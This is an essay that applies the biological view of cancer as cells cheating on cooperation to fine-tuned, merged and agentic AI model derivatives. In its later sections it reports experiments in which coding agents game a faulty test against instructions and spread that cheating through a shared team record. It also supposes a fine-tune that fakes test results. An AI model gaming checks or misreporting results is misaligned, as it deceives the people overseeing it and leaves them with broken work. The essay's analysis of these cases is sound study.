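# Cancer as cheating on cooperation, applied to fine-tuned, merged and agentic derivatives of an AI model

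## What does it mean to say that cancer cells cheat?

Cancer is a group of diseases in which some of a body's own cells multiply when they should not and, in the worst cases, spread into tissues where they do not belong. Most accounts start from damaged genes, but some evolutionary biologists start from cooperation. They see an animal or a plant as a society of cells, each of which gives up some of its chances to multiply so that the whole can live, and a cancer as a line of cells that has stopped contributing but still takes the benefits. They call this cheating. *Cancer across the tree of life* (Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues, 2015), the standard statement of the idea, lists five kinds of cooperation that every complex body depends on and describes cancer as their breakdown.

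The description is general enough to try on things that are not alive. People copy trained AI models, train them further, merge them and equip them to carry out long tasks, and a model altered in one of these ways may lose a restraint that the original had. Hardly anyone has worked out how closely this resembles cancer. The answer depends on what biologists mean by cheating, which is narrower than the everyday meaning.

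### Why a body depends on restraint

*Revised Estimates for the Number of Human and Bacteria Cells* (Sender, Fuchs and Milo, 2016) estimates that a 70 kg man has about 30 trillion human cells. The body replaces roughly 330 billion of them, or about 1%, every day, according to figures compiled by Scientific American. Nearly all the new cells come from cell division, and each division can introduce errors into the copied DNA.

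Suppose a copying error makes one cell in the lining of the gut divide slightly more often than its neighbours, and its daughters inherit the error. Natural selection acts on anything that copies itself with heritable differences, so inside the gut it favours the faster-dividing line, whatever happens later to the animal. Biologists define fitness as how many lasting copies or descendants something leaves compared with its rivals. The error raises the gut cell's fitness but lowers the animal's.

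A body's cells have almost the same genes because they grow from a single fertilised egg, and this removes much of the conflict between them. The psychologist Athena Aktipis and colleagues count this as a partial solution. It is only partial because mutations keep arising. *Principles of cooperation across systems* (Aktipis, 2015) argues that all large cooperative systems, even those whose members are nearly identical, need several overlapping layers of checks. It also points out that evolution suppresses cheating only strongly enough, and for long enough, to get a body to reproductive age in working order, which fits the way cancer becomes more common as people get older.

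Some of these checks come from outside the cell. Cells normally divide only when their neighbours release growth signals, and the immune system destroys many that misbehave. For the checks inside the cell, Aktipis's Scientific American article *How Evolution Helps Us Understand Cancer and Control It* gives the gene TP53 as the main example. Signs of trouble, such as a rising number of mutations or a build-up of malformed proteins, activate the gene. Its protein then halts division and starts DNA repair, and it triggers the cell's death if the repair fails. Humans inherit two copies of TP53, while elephants have 40 copies of their version. Aktipis is among the scientists who think these extra copies are why elephants rarely get cancer despite their size.

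### Five kinds of cooperation

Aktipis and colleagues use the term "foundations of multicellularity" for the five things that cells in any complex body must do for one another.

The most obvious foundation of cooperation between cells is that they refrain from dividing. In an adult animal, stem cells and their immediate descendants divide freely, as do the cells of a few regenerative tissues such as the liver. Almost all other cells are kept from dividing by redundant controls on the cell cycle, even in skin and gut, which renew themselves constantly. A cell that starts to divide when it shouldn't tends to either self-destruct or permanently stop dividing. A cell cheats on this foundation by dividing anyway.

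Bodies also need cells to die at the right time. Programmed cell death shapes organs in the embryo, adjusts the numbers of different cell types and clears away tissue that is no longer needed. In an adult, it removes cells that are infected, malformed or multiplying out of control. A cell cheats on this form of cooperation by surviving when it should have died. From the outside, this can be hard to distinguish from excess division, since a lump may grow because too many cells are born or because too few die.

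It is less obvious what a cell would gain by neglecting its job in the division of labour. Specialised cells spend resources on tasks that don't help them multiply, such as making mucus or carrying oxygen, and most types can no longer divide once they are fully specialised, or differentiated. Compton, Hanlon and colleagues (2022), in *A Missing Hallmark of Cancer*, compare a fast-renewing tissue to a conveyor belt. Stem cells at one end produce half-specialised cells, which divide for a while, mature, then die and leave the tissue. A dangerous mutation in a half-specialised cell usually leaves with it, before the cell's descendants can acquire the further mutations needed for cancer. The biologist John Cairns made this point in 1975.

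A growth can start when cells leave the normal path of maturation. A stem cell can produce only more stem cells and no working descendants, or a half-specialised cell can stop maturing and keep renewing itself. In both cases, the cell's descendants outgrow neighbours that still put resources into the tissue's work. Some mathematical models predict that most cancers begin among half-specialised cells because they far outnumber stem cells, even though they need extra mutations.

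A large body must also supply the cells deep inside it, which cannot get enough oxygen and food by diffusion. Animals do this with blood vessels, and plants with vessels for water and sap. Tumours release the signals that make new blood vessels grow towards them. Many also switch to a fast but wasteful way of breaking down sugar, and take up so much glucose that they show up on a PET scan.

That same switch damages the last of the five foundations, the upkeep of the space between cells. Cells build and repair the mesh of structural proteins around them, the extracellular matrix, and depend on one another to clear away waste. The by-products of the wasteful metabolism degrade this space, and many cancer cells also release enzymes that dissolve the mesh, which helps them invade neighbouring tissue.

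Aktipis and colleagues sort the five kinds of cheating into two groups. Cheating on cell division and cell death is "demographic" because it changes how many cells there are, while cheating on labour, supply and upkeep is "economic" because it changes the conditions in which the cells live. A body with only economic cheating might have badly specialised cells and degraded tissue but no tumour.

### What the definition requires

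The 2015 paper defines cheating as a "breakdown of shared rules" that "leads to a fitness advantage" for the cell. The rules include any behaviour that the genes encode, such as ceasing to divide when growth signals stop. So a cell cheats only if it breaks a rule that the others keep and leaves more descendants as a result. A mutant cell that ignores the rule and promptly dies has not cheated. A cell that divides rapidly in a healing wound is not cheating either, because the rule there is to divide.

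A mutation happens by accident, the cell's descendants multiply, and "cheating" is the name for that result. The term doesn't imply intent, and Aktipis and colleagues add that they don't mean an evolved strategy either, such as one might attribute to a cuckoo. Their formal definition also leaves out harm to the body, although the paper treats that harm throughout as a result of lost cooperation. This omission matters when looking for cheating in systems where breaking a rule might benefit the breaker and hurt nobody.

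Researchers disagree about whether "cheating" is a literal description. Aktipis wrote in Scientific American that cheating is "not merely a metaphor", while *The Elephant and the Spandrel*, a 2024 paper on the evolution of tumour suppression, treats talk of detecting cheaters as a useful analogy. Salzet (2026), in *Cancer, collapse, and the politics of somatic evolution*, extends the social language, describing the body as a social contract enforced by tumour-suppressing genes, tissue structure and immune surveillance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cancer* (2019) presents the cooperation view alongside rival accounts, including one on which cancer begins with disorder in the organisation of a tissue and another that traces it to a small population of self-renewing stem cells.

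### The match with the hallmarks of cancer

Most cancer researchers organise the subject with a different list. In 2000 Douglas Hanahan and Robert Weinberg proposed six "hallmarks of cancer", abilities that nearly all human tumours acquire on the way to malignancy. They added two more in 2011. They compiled the list from what tumours do, with no theory of cooperation behind it, so it offers a reasonable check on the five foundations. If cancer is cheating, each hallmark ought to look like a breach of one of them. This is how the two lined up in 2015:

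| Foundation | How cheating shows itself | Matching hallmark |
|---|---|---|
| Control of proliferation | Uncontrolled division | Sustained growth signals; evading growth suppressors; replicative immortality |
| Controlled cell death | Inappropriate survival | Resisting cell death |
| Division of labour | Loss of specialisation | None |
| Resource allocation | Monopolised supplies | Growing new blood vessels; altered metabolism |
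| Upkeep of the shared environment | Destruction of surrounding tissue | Invasion, in part |

The caps on the ends of chromosomes shorten with every division, and when they run out the cell stops dividing. Cancer cells gain replicative immortality by rebuilding the caps, as The Jackson Laboratory's *The Hallmarks of Cancer* (2026) explains. The hallmark missing from the table, evading the immune system, fits best beside resisting cell death, and Aktipis pairs the two in the Scientific American article.

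The match is good, but two rows did not fit. Invasion and metastasis, the seeding of tumours elsewhere in the body, form a single hallmark, but only invasion follows from damage to the surrounding tissue. Metastasis seemed to require cheating on several foundations at once. The other problem was that no hallmark matched division of labour. Hanahan and Weinberg discussed blocked specialisation in their original paper but, according to Compton and colleagues, left it off the list because nobody could yet separate it from a failure to respond to stop signals or from limitless division. Later work did separate them. Insulin-producing cells in the pancreas, liver cells and some immune cells are fully specialised and still divide, so losing a specialised identity is different from losing the limits on growth. Compton and colleagues also assembled genetic and microscopic evidence of disrupted specialisation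 for each of the 20 most common cancers worldwide.

The hallmarks of cancer now include disrupted specialisation. Hanahan's *Hallmarks of Cancer* (2022) raised the prospect of making it a separate hallmark, called phenotypic plasticity. Hanahan's January 2026 update has nine hallmarks, according to Cell Press' *A framework for understanding (and researching) what causes human cancers*, and phenotypic plasticity is the ninth. *Chaperone-mediated autophagy as a regulator of hallmarks of cancer* (Tiwari, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the capacity of cancer cells to escape their final specialised state.

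The framework probably deserves some credit for that, because it pointed to a specific gap in the standard list seven years before Hanahan proposed to fill it. But the observation itself was old, since pathologists had long graded tumours by how much specialisation their cells retain. Aktipis and colleagues supplied a reason to give it a separate entry.

### Cheating across the tree of life

A list that fits human tumours might only reflect something peculiar to humans, or to the laboratory mice used in much cancer research. Aktipis and colleagues therefore looked across complex multicellular life, which by their count has arisen seven times from separate single-celled ancestors: in animals, two groups of fungi, land plants, green algae, red algae and brown algae. If cancer is a failure of cooperation, something like it should occur wherever cells depend on one another. They searched the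 literature for tumours and for "cancer-like" growths, a looser category that includes any abnormal mass with disordered cell division and specialisation, whether or not it invades other tissue.

They found many examples. Corals grow smooth white tumours that destroy their normal structure and reduce their fertility; in one survey in the Philippines, 39 per cent of the massive *Porites* corals had them. A mutant form of the mould *Aspergillus nidulans*, known as "fluffy", grows as a fast, unspecialised mass that does not respond to growth inhibitors and overruns neighbouring colonies. Cultivated mushrooms sometimes produce gills on top of the cap. Red and brown algae form calluses of disorganised cells, and cacti grow fan-shaped crests. In some mutants of *Volvox*, a green alga that lives as a ball of thousands of cells, swimming cells that normally never reproduce enlarge and become reproductive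 cells.

The paper emphasises the breakdown of division of labour. Undifferentiated or disorganised cells appeared in every form of multicellularity with reported cancer-like growths. Excess division or survival did too, as expected, but loss of specialisation drew attention because the hallmarks of cancer did not include it at the time. Evidence of cheating on resource supply or the shared environment came only from animals and plants, and evidence of metastasis came almost only from animals. The paper also concludes that every report combined a demographic form of cheating with an economic one, and that a growth may need both. The claim about every report looks a little too strong, because the paper's own entry on *Volvox* mentions only the economic form.

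The phrase "all forms" needs qualifying. Among animals, the paper found no reported tumours in sponges, comb jellies, acorn worms or placozoans (tiny flat creatures with four cell types). It also found none in the group of green algae that includes sea lettuce. These organisms may resist cancer, or perhaps few people have looked for it. The literature also focuses heavily on animals.

A bigger weakness is how the survey identifies cheating. By definition, a cheating cell gains a fitness advantage, but published descriptions of lumps seldom measure one. In most cases Aktipis and colleagues infer the advantage from appearance. They take a mass as a sign that cells divided too much or died too little, and disorder as a sign that cells stopped doing their specialised work. That inference is sensible for a tumour that keeps growing, but shakier for a mushroom with gills in the wrong place, which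 they concede may be a malformation. Some of the growths also depend on an infection. In red algae, bacteria cause galls that spread along the plant, but the secondary growths carry the bacteria with them and seem never to have become independent. The survey therefore makes a strong case that the five kinds of cooperation fail in recognisable ways across very different bodies, but it offers much less evidence that the failing cells gained a fitness advantage each time.

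### The 2025 revision

Ten years later, *Multicellular cooperation and the hallmarks of cancer* (Maley, Boddy and colleagues, 2025) revised the framework. Three of the four biologists who wrote it had also co-written the original paper. It now counts at least ten origins of complex multicellularity, with more independent origins among the algae and fungi. It repeats the claim that cancer-like growths occur in every lineage, but relies on the 2015 survey for this, not a new one.

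The original paper presented the foundations as new to multicellular life. Maley and colleagues' main change is to say that evolution probably adapted them from abilities that single cells already had. Single-celled organisms slow their division when food runs short or when chemical cues indicate crowding. Many of them have some form of programmed death. Bacteria living together in a film build a shared matrix with channels that deliver nutrients, and they take on different roles. Multicellular bodies added control over these abilities, so that cells respond to signals from the group, for the good of the group, even when this harms them.

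The 2015 version did not bring out that cheating can therefore harm the cheater. If a gene once served the single cell's own survival, a mutation that breaks its cooperative role may also break something the cell needs. Maley and colleagues give fasting as an example. Healthy cells stop dividing when nutrients run low, which protects them. Cancer cells often keep dividing, which exposes them to chemotherapy drugs that kill dividing cells. Whether a given breach of cooperation helps the cell therefore depends on the cell's circumstances.

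They also add a sixth foundation, proximity, because cells must stay close together to benefit from one another. Invasion and metastasis, which had fitted awkwardly under damage to the environment, now count as cheating on proximity, since the cells involved leave their original tissue. The change leaves a smaller problem, because upkeep of the environment now has no hallmark of its own. Maley and colleagues take this as a hint that the standard list is missing an entry. For software, the nearest equivalent of proximity might be staying on the machines where somebody put it, which would make proximity part of the question of copying and spread.

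A drawback of closeness is that cells in a tissue cannot move away from cheaters, as cooperators in a loose population can, so the body has to find and remove cheaters where they are. Cancer cells that cheat on the body can also cooperate with one another. They exchange growth factors and help one another hide from the immune system, and some travel in clusters. Aktipis cites a study in which clusters of tumour cells in the bloodstream were 23 to 50 times as likely as single cells to start a new tumour.

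### Weights, instances and derivatives

Applying this to AI requires a few terms. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, that training gradually adjusts. If the developer publishes the weights, it is an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter on their own computer. Other developers keep the weights private and sell access over the internet.

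An instance is one running copy of a model. When a thousand people question the same chatbot at once, a thousand instances may be running, all using the same weights. Closing one conversation ends that instance and leaves the weights unchanged.

A derivative is a system made from an existing model in one of three ways. The first, fine-tuning, changes the weights through further training, or occasionally through direct editing. For example, an insurance company might download an open-weight model and train it on several thousand old letters so that it drafts replies in the company's style. The fine-tuned model can still do most of what the original could, and its weights differ slightly throughout.

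Merging combines the weights of two or more related models. The simplest method averages the corresponding weights. This is possible only if the models share the same internal layout, and it usually works only if they descend from a common ancestor. A hobbyist who likes one model for its storytelling and another for how well it follows instructions can merge them in the hope of getting both strengths without further training. The merged model has two parents, whereas a cell in the body ordinarily has one.

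An agentic derivative is a model with tools, memory and instructions that let it act over many steps. A coding assistant, for example, reads a software project, edits the files, runs the tests and tries again when they fail.

Hugging Face, which runs the best-known public site for sharing models, records some of these relationships. Its *Hub documentation* lists four ways one model can descend from another: fine-tune, adapter, merge and quantised version. An adapter is a small set of extra numbers that modifies a model's behaviour while leaving the original file intact, so it is in effect a form of fine-tuning. A quantised version has its numbers rounded to save memory, and is closer to a compressed copy than to a new model. The list omits agentic derivatives, whose weights may be identical to the original's. Whatever is new about their behaviour can come entirely from their instructions,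 stored memory and tools.

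## What would a derivative of an AI model be cheating on?

A tumour cell that divides without limit in a laboratory dish is not cheating on anything, because the rule against dividing belongs to a body and there is no body in the dish. Likewise, we have to say what a fine-tuned, merged or agentic model belongs to before we can ask whether it is cheating. The answer is usually obvious for an animal's cells but not for AI models, and much of the comparison with cancer depends on it.

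### What makes a body one thing

An ordinary liver cell dies with the animal and can't found a new one, so its genes reach the next generation only if the animal reproduces. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* (2023), a review of how groups turn into organisms, treats this shared fate as central. On its account, a group becomes an individual to the extent that its members' evolutionary interests coincide.

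Interests coincide most fully among clones, and *Multicellularity in animals* (Howe, Rink and colleagues, 2022) explains why. A gene that makes a cell give up an amount *c* of its own reproduction, and so adds *b* to the reproduction of its neighbours, can spread if *r* × *b* is greater than *c*. Here *r*, the relatedness, is the probability that a neighbour carries the same gene. In a body grown from one fertilised egg, *r* is 1, so the gene can spread whenever *b* is greater than *c*. Cells of the slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum* live separately and gather into a body to disperse. Their average relatedness in the wild is 0.98, which still leaves room for selfish lines that take more than their share of places among the spores.

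Mutation keeps making an animal's cells genetically different. A new mutation appears in one cell but not its neighbours, so their relatedness *r* for that gene is 0, however alike the cells are otherwise. Starting each generation from a single cell limits the damage, because an egg with an uncooperative mutation produces an animal made entirely of uncooperative cells, and that animal competes poorly with others.

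Many animals also set aside their germline, the cells that will become eggs or sperm, early in development. The roundworm *C. elegans* does this after four cell divisions. From then on, a mutation in any other tissue dies with the animal, so a cheating cell there leaves no descendants that outlive the animal.

Many animals manage without these arrangements. *Hydra*, a small freshwater animal, mostly reproduces by budding, and for decades laboratories have kept flatworms that multiply only by splitting in two. According to Howe and colleagues, those flatworms seem to function as well as their sexual relatives. *Contextual organismality* (Díaz‐Muñoz, Boddy and colleagues, 2016) describes an organism as a biological entity with low conflict and high cooperation among its parts. Under this description, being an organism is a matter of degree and can depend on circumstances.

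A body also has to deal with cells that break its rules, since their neighbours cannot move away. Salzet sorts the defences into checks inside the cell, policing from outside by the immune system and the structure of tissues, and limits on which cells may divide, where, and with what supplies. Policing can limit conflict even where interests diverge. Honeybee workers, for example, are less closely related because their queen mates with many males, but they quickly remove eggs that other workers lay. Howe and colleagues doubt that such enforcement alone could turn a group into a body, because it reduces conflict without eliminating it.

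### Four candidates for the whole

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a law article about liability for harm by AI agents, raises the question of whether seventeen running instances of Anthropic's model Claude are one agent or seventeen. Copying also makes counting harder, because a person may copy only an agent's weights, its weights and instructions, or the entire conversation so far.

*The Pando Problem*, a 2025 essay, compares the difficulty of defining an individual AI to that of defining an individual in Pando, a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspen trees in Utah that share one root system. Cutting down one tree leaves the others standing, but by some estimates the whole grove is the largest organism on Earth. The essay's candidates for an individual AI range from a single conversation to all of today's leading AI systems together.

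A derivative can cheat only on something whose parts could break its rules. Four candidates are worth comparing with a body: a developer's fleet of instances, a team of agents working on one task, the family of derivatives of an open-weight model, and the wider system of people and models.

| Candidate | Shared fate | Common descent | Reproduces as a unit | Deals with rule-breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
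| Developer's fleet | In part | Yes | No | Yes, through the developer |
| Team of agents | While the task lasts | Sometimes | No | In part |
| Family of derivatives | No | Yes | No | No common authority |
| People and models | Loosely | No | No | In part, through laws and companies |

A fleet's instances are more alike than the cells of any animal, because they all run the same weights. The stored weights work a little like a germline, since every instance starts from them and no conversation changes them unless the developer later trains on the records. The developer can monitor the instances, stop one, or withdraw the model and end them all. But the instances don't depend on one another's work, as cells do, and closing one doesn't affect the next. They can differ only in their instructions, memory and conversation, which leaves little for selection to act on.

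The agents in a team more plausibly share a fate. *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Barbi, Yoran and Geva, 2025) describes a game in which each agent holds part of the information and any agent can end the game by guessing the answer. One rash guess loses the game for everybody. Teams did better with monitors that looked for signs of confusion and intervened before an agent acted. But a rash guess is not cheating, because the agent that makes it gains nothing.

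A team's ancestry is often mixed. According to *How to Count AIs*, even a "single" AI agent is often made up of instances of several models, which makes it closer to a slime mould than to an animal. A team also normally breaks up when its task ends, without producing another team.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides some direct evidence on how well teams police themselves. Vaid gave agents programming problems that included one faulty test, which correct code failed. The instructions forbade writing code merely to pass that test, but an honest agent could still submit correct code or report the fault. Vaid calls the forbidden shortcut cheating in the ordinary sense of gaming a test, and makes no claim about fitness.

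Only 7% of agents working alone took the shortcut. Among teams running the same model, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's shortcut marked "accepted" in a shared record took it too. Vaid then added an AI reviewer, which approved just 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents that saw the cheat in the record, nearly always marked "rejected", went on to cheat. When a body kills a mutant cell, that cell's line usually ends, but the rejected cheats stayed in the record where other agents could read them.

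Warnings from honest agents worked better. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 teammates to cheat, but the number fell to 12 after one warning and to 2 after two. Warnings worked much less well once the cheat had been accepted into the record. Cheating also depended on the model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a swarm of agents outside the laboratory in which unwanted behaviour seems to have spread, with no evidence so far that any agent tried to report or stop it.

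A family of derivatives resembles a body in its common descent and in almost nothing else. Every fine-tune begins from one released set of weights, much as a body begins from one egg. But deleting one fine-tune leaves the rest unchanged, and none depends on another to do its job. Seedlings from one tree seem a closer comparison than cells in one body. *The Pando Problem* allows that a model family might count as one individual, but the case it describes is a model that keeps a fairly consistent character, name and deployment through successive updates. Derivatives that unconnected people make for unrelated purposes don't fit that description.

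Merging two models from the same family has a near equivalent in biology. Colonies of the sea squirt *Botryllus* can fuse, and Howe and colleagues describe strains that then stop helping to build the shared body but still fill its reproductive organs. A merged model is unlikely to have this problem, because averaging two sets of weights produces one new set, with no separate lines left to compete.

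The last candidate is the wider system of people and models, which is what most people worry about when they worry about AI. It is also the candidate least like a body. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, argues that people and AI would form a new evolutionary individual only if reproduction and heredity operated on the combination. Human–AI pairings would need to produce further pairings that resemble them, so that natural selection could favour some pairings over others.

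Rainey, an evolutionary biologist, describes three ways this might come about or be approached. AI systems might persist without reproducing while changing the conditions under which people evolve. They might instead form reproducing lineages and enter partnerships with people, as the ancestors of our cells did with the bacteria that became mitochondria. Or children might reliably inherit AI systems derived from their parents' systems. Rainey places today's large language models in the first group, because developers retrain and update them but they don't reproduce independently. This fits a model that one company hosts and updates better than an open-weight model, which already has branching descendants, though people do the copying.

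Businesses might reach this point sooner than families. They compete and vary but do not ordinarily reproduce. Rainey suggests that if an AI system held a firm's routines, knowledge and decision-making, people could copy it into a new setting, where it would recruit staff and produce a similar firm. Competition could then act on lineages of firms. This is still speculation, as Rainey acknowledges.

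The wider system could still be a cooperating whole without being an organism. Aktipis and colleagues define cooperation as passing on benefits or coordinating actions in a way that raises the fitness of a larger group "and/or facilitates shared goals". A hospital or a software company would qualify because its members share goals. But breaking the rules of such a whole may be more like tax evasion than cancer.

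### A test in four questions

The 2015 definition of cheating gives three questions to ask about any suspected cheater: whether there is a whole, which shared rule the suspect breaks, and whether breaking that rule lets it leave more copies or longer-lasting ones. A fourth question, whether the whole is harmed, comes from the same paper's description of what cancer does to an organism.

The first question has to be what whole, if any, a derivative belongs to, because a rule is shared only among the members of something. Common ancestry is not enough to establish membership. One should also be able to say who the other members are and what they do for one another.

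To say that a derivative is cheating, we need to specify which rule it breaks. This might be a restraint that training put into the weights, an instruction to a team, or a condition in a licence, and these can conflict. When Vaid put agents into teams with an empty record, 33% cheated in the first round, and a further experiment traced this to a sentence telling them that code which passes the visible tests is accepted. The written rule forbade the shortcut but the acceptance procedure rewarded it, so whether taking it counts as cheating depends on which of the two the team actually follows.

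The question about copies separates cheating from malfunction. To count as cheating, a derivative must have an advantage over rivals that keep the rule, and that advantage must come from breaking it. If a derivative that ignores a rule is popular because it is fast or free, its popularity is not evidence of cheating. Even a widely copied derivative can count for little in the long run if no later models descend from it. Biologists call a class's share in distant generations its reproductive value.

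Without the question about harm, the test would count much healthy competition as cheating. In developing fruit flies, vigorous cells replace weaker neighbours, which die. Howe and colleagues call this competition without conflict, because the replacement benefits the whole animal, including the genes the losers share with the winners. A fine-tune that displaces an older model because it translates better is a similar case. Harm can be hard to judge even in biology. Aktipis and colleagues speculate that some of the genetic instability behind cancer-like growths in plants may also produce variants that help a plant survive stress.

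A derivative that meets all four criteria cheats the way cancer cells do. One that gains copies by breaking a shared rule but harms nobody meets the 2015 definition of cheating, though comparing it to a cancer would be odd.

### One fine-tune on a private computer

Suppose someone downloads an open-weight model whose developer trained it to refuse requests for malware. They fine-tune it until it stops refusing, use it alone, and never upload it. Has the model cheated?

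If the whole is the developer's fleet, the test ends at its first step, because the fine-tune has different weights, runs on somebody else's machine, and never belonged to the fleet.

If the whole is the family of derivatives, the fine-tune has at least lost its parent's refusals, and someone might well call it a mutant. But the other derivatives never relied on those refusals, which protected people and did nothing for other models. The fine-tune exists as one copy on one disk and does not harm the family.

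The answer changes if the owner connects the fine-tune to several other models as a team of coding agents and it starts to fake test results. The fine-tune now belongs to a whole, and by breaking its rules it leaves the team with software that doesn't work. It gains if the owner believes the faked results, runs more instances of it and drops the honest models. That would come close to cheating in the full sense, but it might not resemble cancer. Aktipis and colleagues point out that a slime mould's body gathers cells from different lineages, so a cheater there may be better described as a parasite than as a tumour. The same would apply to a fine-tune that joins a team of unrelated models.

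Finally, take the whole to be the system of people and models, and suppose the owner uses the fine-tune to write malware that shuts down a hospital. The fine-tune has lost a rule that society cares about, and people suffer. But there is still only one copy of it, and breaking the rule has given it no advantage over its rivals, so this is a crime committed with a tool rather than cheating by the fine-tune. If the owner had used the same file to write a thriller about hackers, nobody would have lost anything.

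None of these answers is more correct than the others, because the choice of whole depends on what one wants to explain. Cells raise a milder version of this problem. The gut is lined with tiny pits called crypts, each containing a few stem cells and their descendants. Aktipis and colleagues suggest that crypts may form a level of selection between the cell and the animal, since they restrain division within themselves and can reproduce by splitting. A gut cell could therefore cheat on its crypt, on the animal, or on both. But a crypt is part of the animal, whereas the four candidates here are not nested in this way, so a fine-tune can belong to one without belonging to the others.

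### Can passive parts cheat?

Moreddu and Levin (2025), in *Cancermorphic Computing Toward Multilevel Machine Intelligence*, argue that robots and computers cannot currently undergo anything like cancer, because they consist of "passive parts with no significant agendas of their own". If they are right, there is no need to ask what a derivative would be cheating on.

The argument rests on a view of cancer in which healthy cells work together towards goals at the scale of the body, such as building and maintaining an organ, and the electrical and chemical signals between them encode the plan. A cancer cell drops out of that network. Its goals shrink to those of its single-celled ancestors, and the rest of the body becomes surroundings for it to exploit. This can happen only if the parts have goals that can differ from those of the whole, and a computer's parts have no such goals. Moreddu and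 Levin regard this as a limitation, and propose borrowing some of cancer's abilities, such as spreading tasks across a network after a failure, to make machines more resilient.

The objection holds for transistors and for a model's individual weights. A weight can't leave its place or multiply at the expense of the others. But the parts of a team of agents are themselves agents, and each can read, plan, write code and carry on over many steps. In Vaid's experiments, every agent that cheated wrote its own code to get past the faulty test, against the instructions. The aim was working software, but these agents settled for passing a check. This could be the same shrinking of goals.

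The resemblance is weaker on a closer look because Vaid's agents, unlike cells, had no earlier independent life to fall back on, and their smaller aim came from the task itself. Of 68 agents working alone that read the sentence about acceptance, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 in teams that had an empty record and no such sentence. The behaviour also mostly disappeared with the conversation, which makes it a weak agenda. Within the same conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in 70% of cases, compared with 32% for those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's written notes, the figure was 39%. Agents that keep their memories through longer projects may behave differently, but these experiments can't settle that.

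Moreddu and Levin, however, are answering a different question. Their account of cancer requires parts with goals, whereas the 2015 definition of cheating by Aktipis and colleagues requires only parts that differ, pass on their differences and leave unequal numbers of copies. A cell with a broken control on its division multiplies without planning to. Changed weights can also spread without having goals, provided that somebody keeps copying them.

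## Does cheating benefit the cheater, in cancer and in AI?

If fitness means lasting copies, a cancer cell may gain nothing by breaking the rules, and then "cheating" is the wrong word for what it does. The mutant that starts a tumour may have billions of descendants, which looks like a large gain, but they die with the patient. A century later the mutant has no living descendants, and neither do the neighbouring cells that kept the rules.

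### The dead-end objection

Biologists often describe cancer as multilevel selection, in which natural selection among the cells of a body favours the tumour while selection among the bodies in a population opposes it. Gardner (2015) rejected that description in *The genetical theory of multilevel selection*, because selection changes a population only through individuals that contribute to later generations, and ordinary tumour cells don't. Gardner (2024), in *Multilevel Selection and Cancer*, makes the point with a joke from the comedian Norm Macdonald, that the cancer dies at the same moment as the patient, so the result is a draw.

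Shpak and Lu made a similar case in a 2016 review of the evolutionary genetics of cancer. According to Okasha's *Cancer and the Levels of Selection* (2021), these critics deny that cancer cells are cheats and think it misleading to compare a body's defences against tumours with the way social groups enforce cooperation. If they are right, much of the framework of Aktipis and colleagues is metaphorical.

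### The argument in symbols

Take a trait that varies between individuals. Let *g* be how much of it an individual's genes confer, and let *v* be the individual's fitness relative to the average. Selection makes the trait more common when *g* and *v* tend to rise together, and their covariance measures that tendency:

$$\Delta E(g) = \mathrm{cov}(v, g)$$

Here *E*(*g*) is the population's average value of the trait, and Δ is the change that selection produces in it.

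When individuals live in groups, this covariance is the sum of two parts, as George Price showed in 1972. The between-group part, *B*, is positive if groups with more of the trait do better than other groups. The within-group part, *W*, is positive if individuals with more of the trait do better than others in their group. For cancer, the individuals are cells and the groups are bodies.

Gardner then weights each class of cells by its reproductive value, which is its share in distant future generations. There are two classes, the germline and the soma, meaning all the other cells, including any tumour. If the soma's share is ε, the germline's is 1 − ε, and the formula becomes

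$$\Delta E(g) = (1-\varepsilon)\,(B_{\text{germ}} + W_{\text{germ}}) + \varepsilon\,(B_{\text{soma}} + W_{\text{soma}})$$

A fast-growing tumour makes $W_{\text{soma}}$ large. But as ε shrinks to zero, everything in the second bracket disappears, however large it was.

Some invented numbers show how much depends on ε. Suppose a gene makes cells divide when they shouldn't. Bodies with the gene in their germline leave fewer offspring, which gives a between-body term of −0.10; this is the figure one would get if half the bodies carried the gene and left a third fewer offspring than the rest. Among somatic cells the gene is a great success, with a within-body term of +0.50, as if half the cells in each body had it and produced all the descendants. Set the other two terms to zero. The total is then

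$$(1-\varepsilon)(-0.10) + \varepsilon(0.50) = -0.10 + 0.60\,\varepsilon$$

At ε = 0, the gene's success among somatic cells has no effect, so the total is −0.10 and the gene declines. At ε = 0.3 the total is +0.08, and the gene spreads even though it kills the bodies that carry it. The total changes sign at ε = 1/6. Setting the between-body term for somatic cells to zero favoured the tumour, since all the cells in a sick body may do badly. If that term is also −0.10, the sign changes at ε = 1/5 instead.

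When ε is tiny, no amount of tumour growth can reverse the result. If ε were one in a million, the within-body term would have to be about 100,000 to cancel the −0.10, but that term can't exceed 1 for a gene that a cell either has or lacks.

### What the critics and defenders agree on

The philosopher Okasha considers the dead-end argument powerful but not decisive. The main reply concerns how bodies first evolved. The biologist Leo Buss argued that conflict between cell lines and the organism shaped how animals develop. According to another theory, cancer cells revert to the behaviour of their single-celled ancestors. Okasha argues that if either is true, it makes sense to treat cancer as a conflict between levels, even though tumours leave no descendants today. In the notation above, ε was probably far from zero in early groups of cells, because a cell that broke away could still live and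 reproduce alone.

Gardner answered in a letter to the British Journal for the Philosophy of Science in August 2024, and Okasha replied eleven days later. Gardner did not address the argument about origins but contested some smaller points. The most interesting is whether the dead-end objection rules out too much. Cancer researchers widely accept that tumours develop through competition between variant cell lines. If competition counts as selection only when it affects distant generations, that model seems to be wrong. Okasha added that most species die out without leaving a daughter species, so selection within them wouldn't count either.

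Gardner answered that competition inside a tumour is selection but adds nothing to the change across generations of organisms. Okasha found this impossible to reconcile with Gardner's 2015 statement that a tumour's growth "cannot correspond to selection in the strict sense" of the theory. Gardner seems to have partly conceded. By the end of the exchange, neither disputed that tumour cells compete or that the competition has almost no lasting effect on the species. Okasha describes cancer as two separate processes of selection, one among cells and one among organisms, which run on different timescales and can affect each other.

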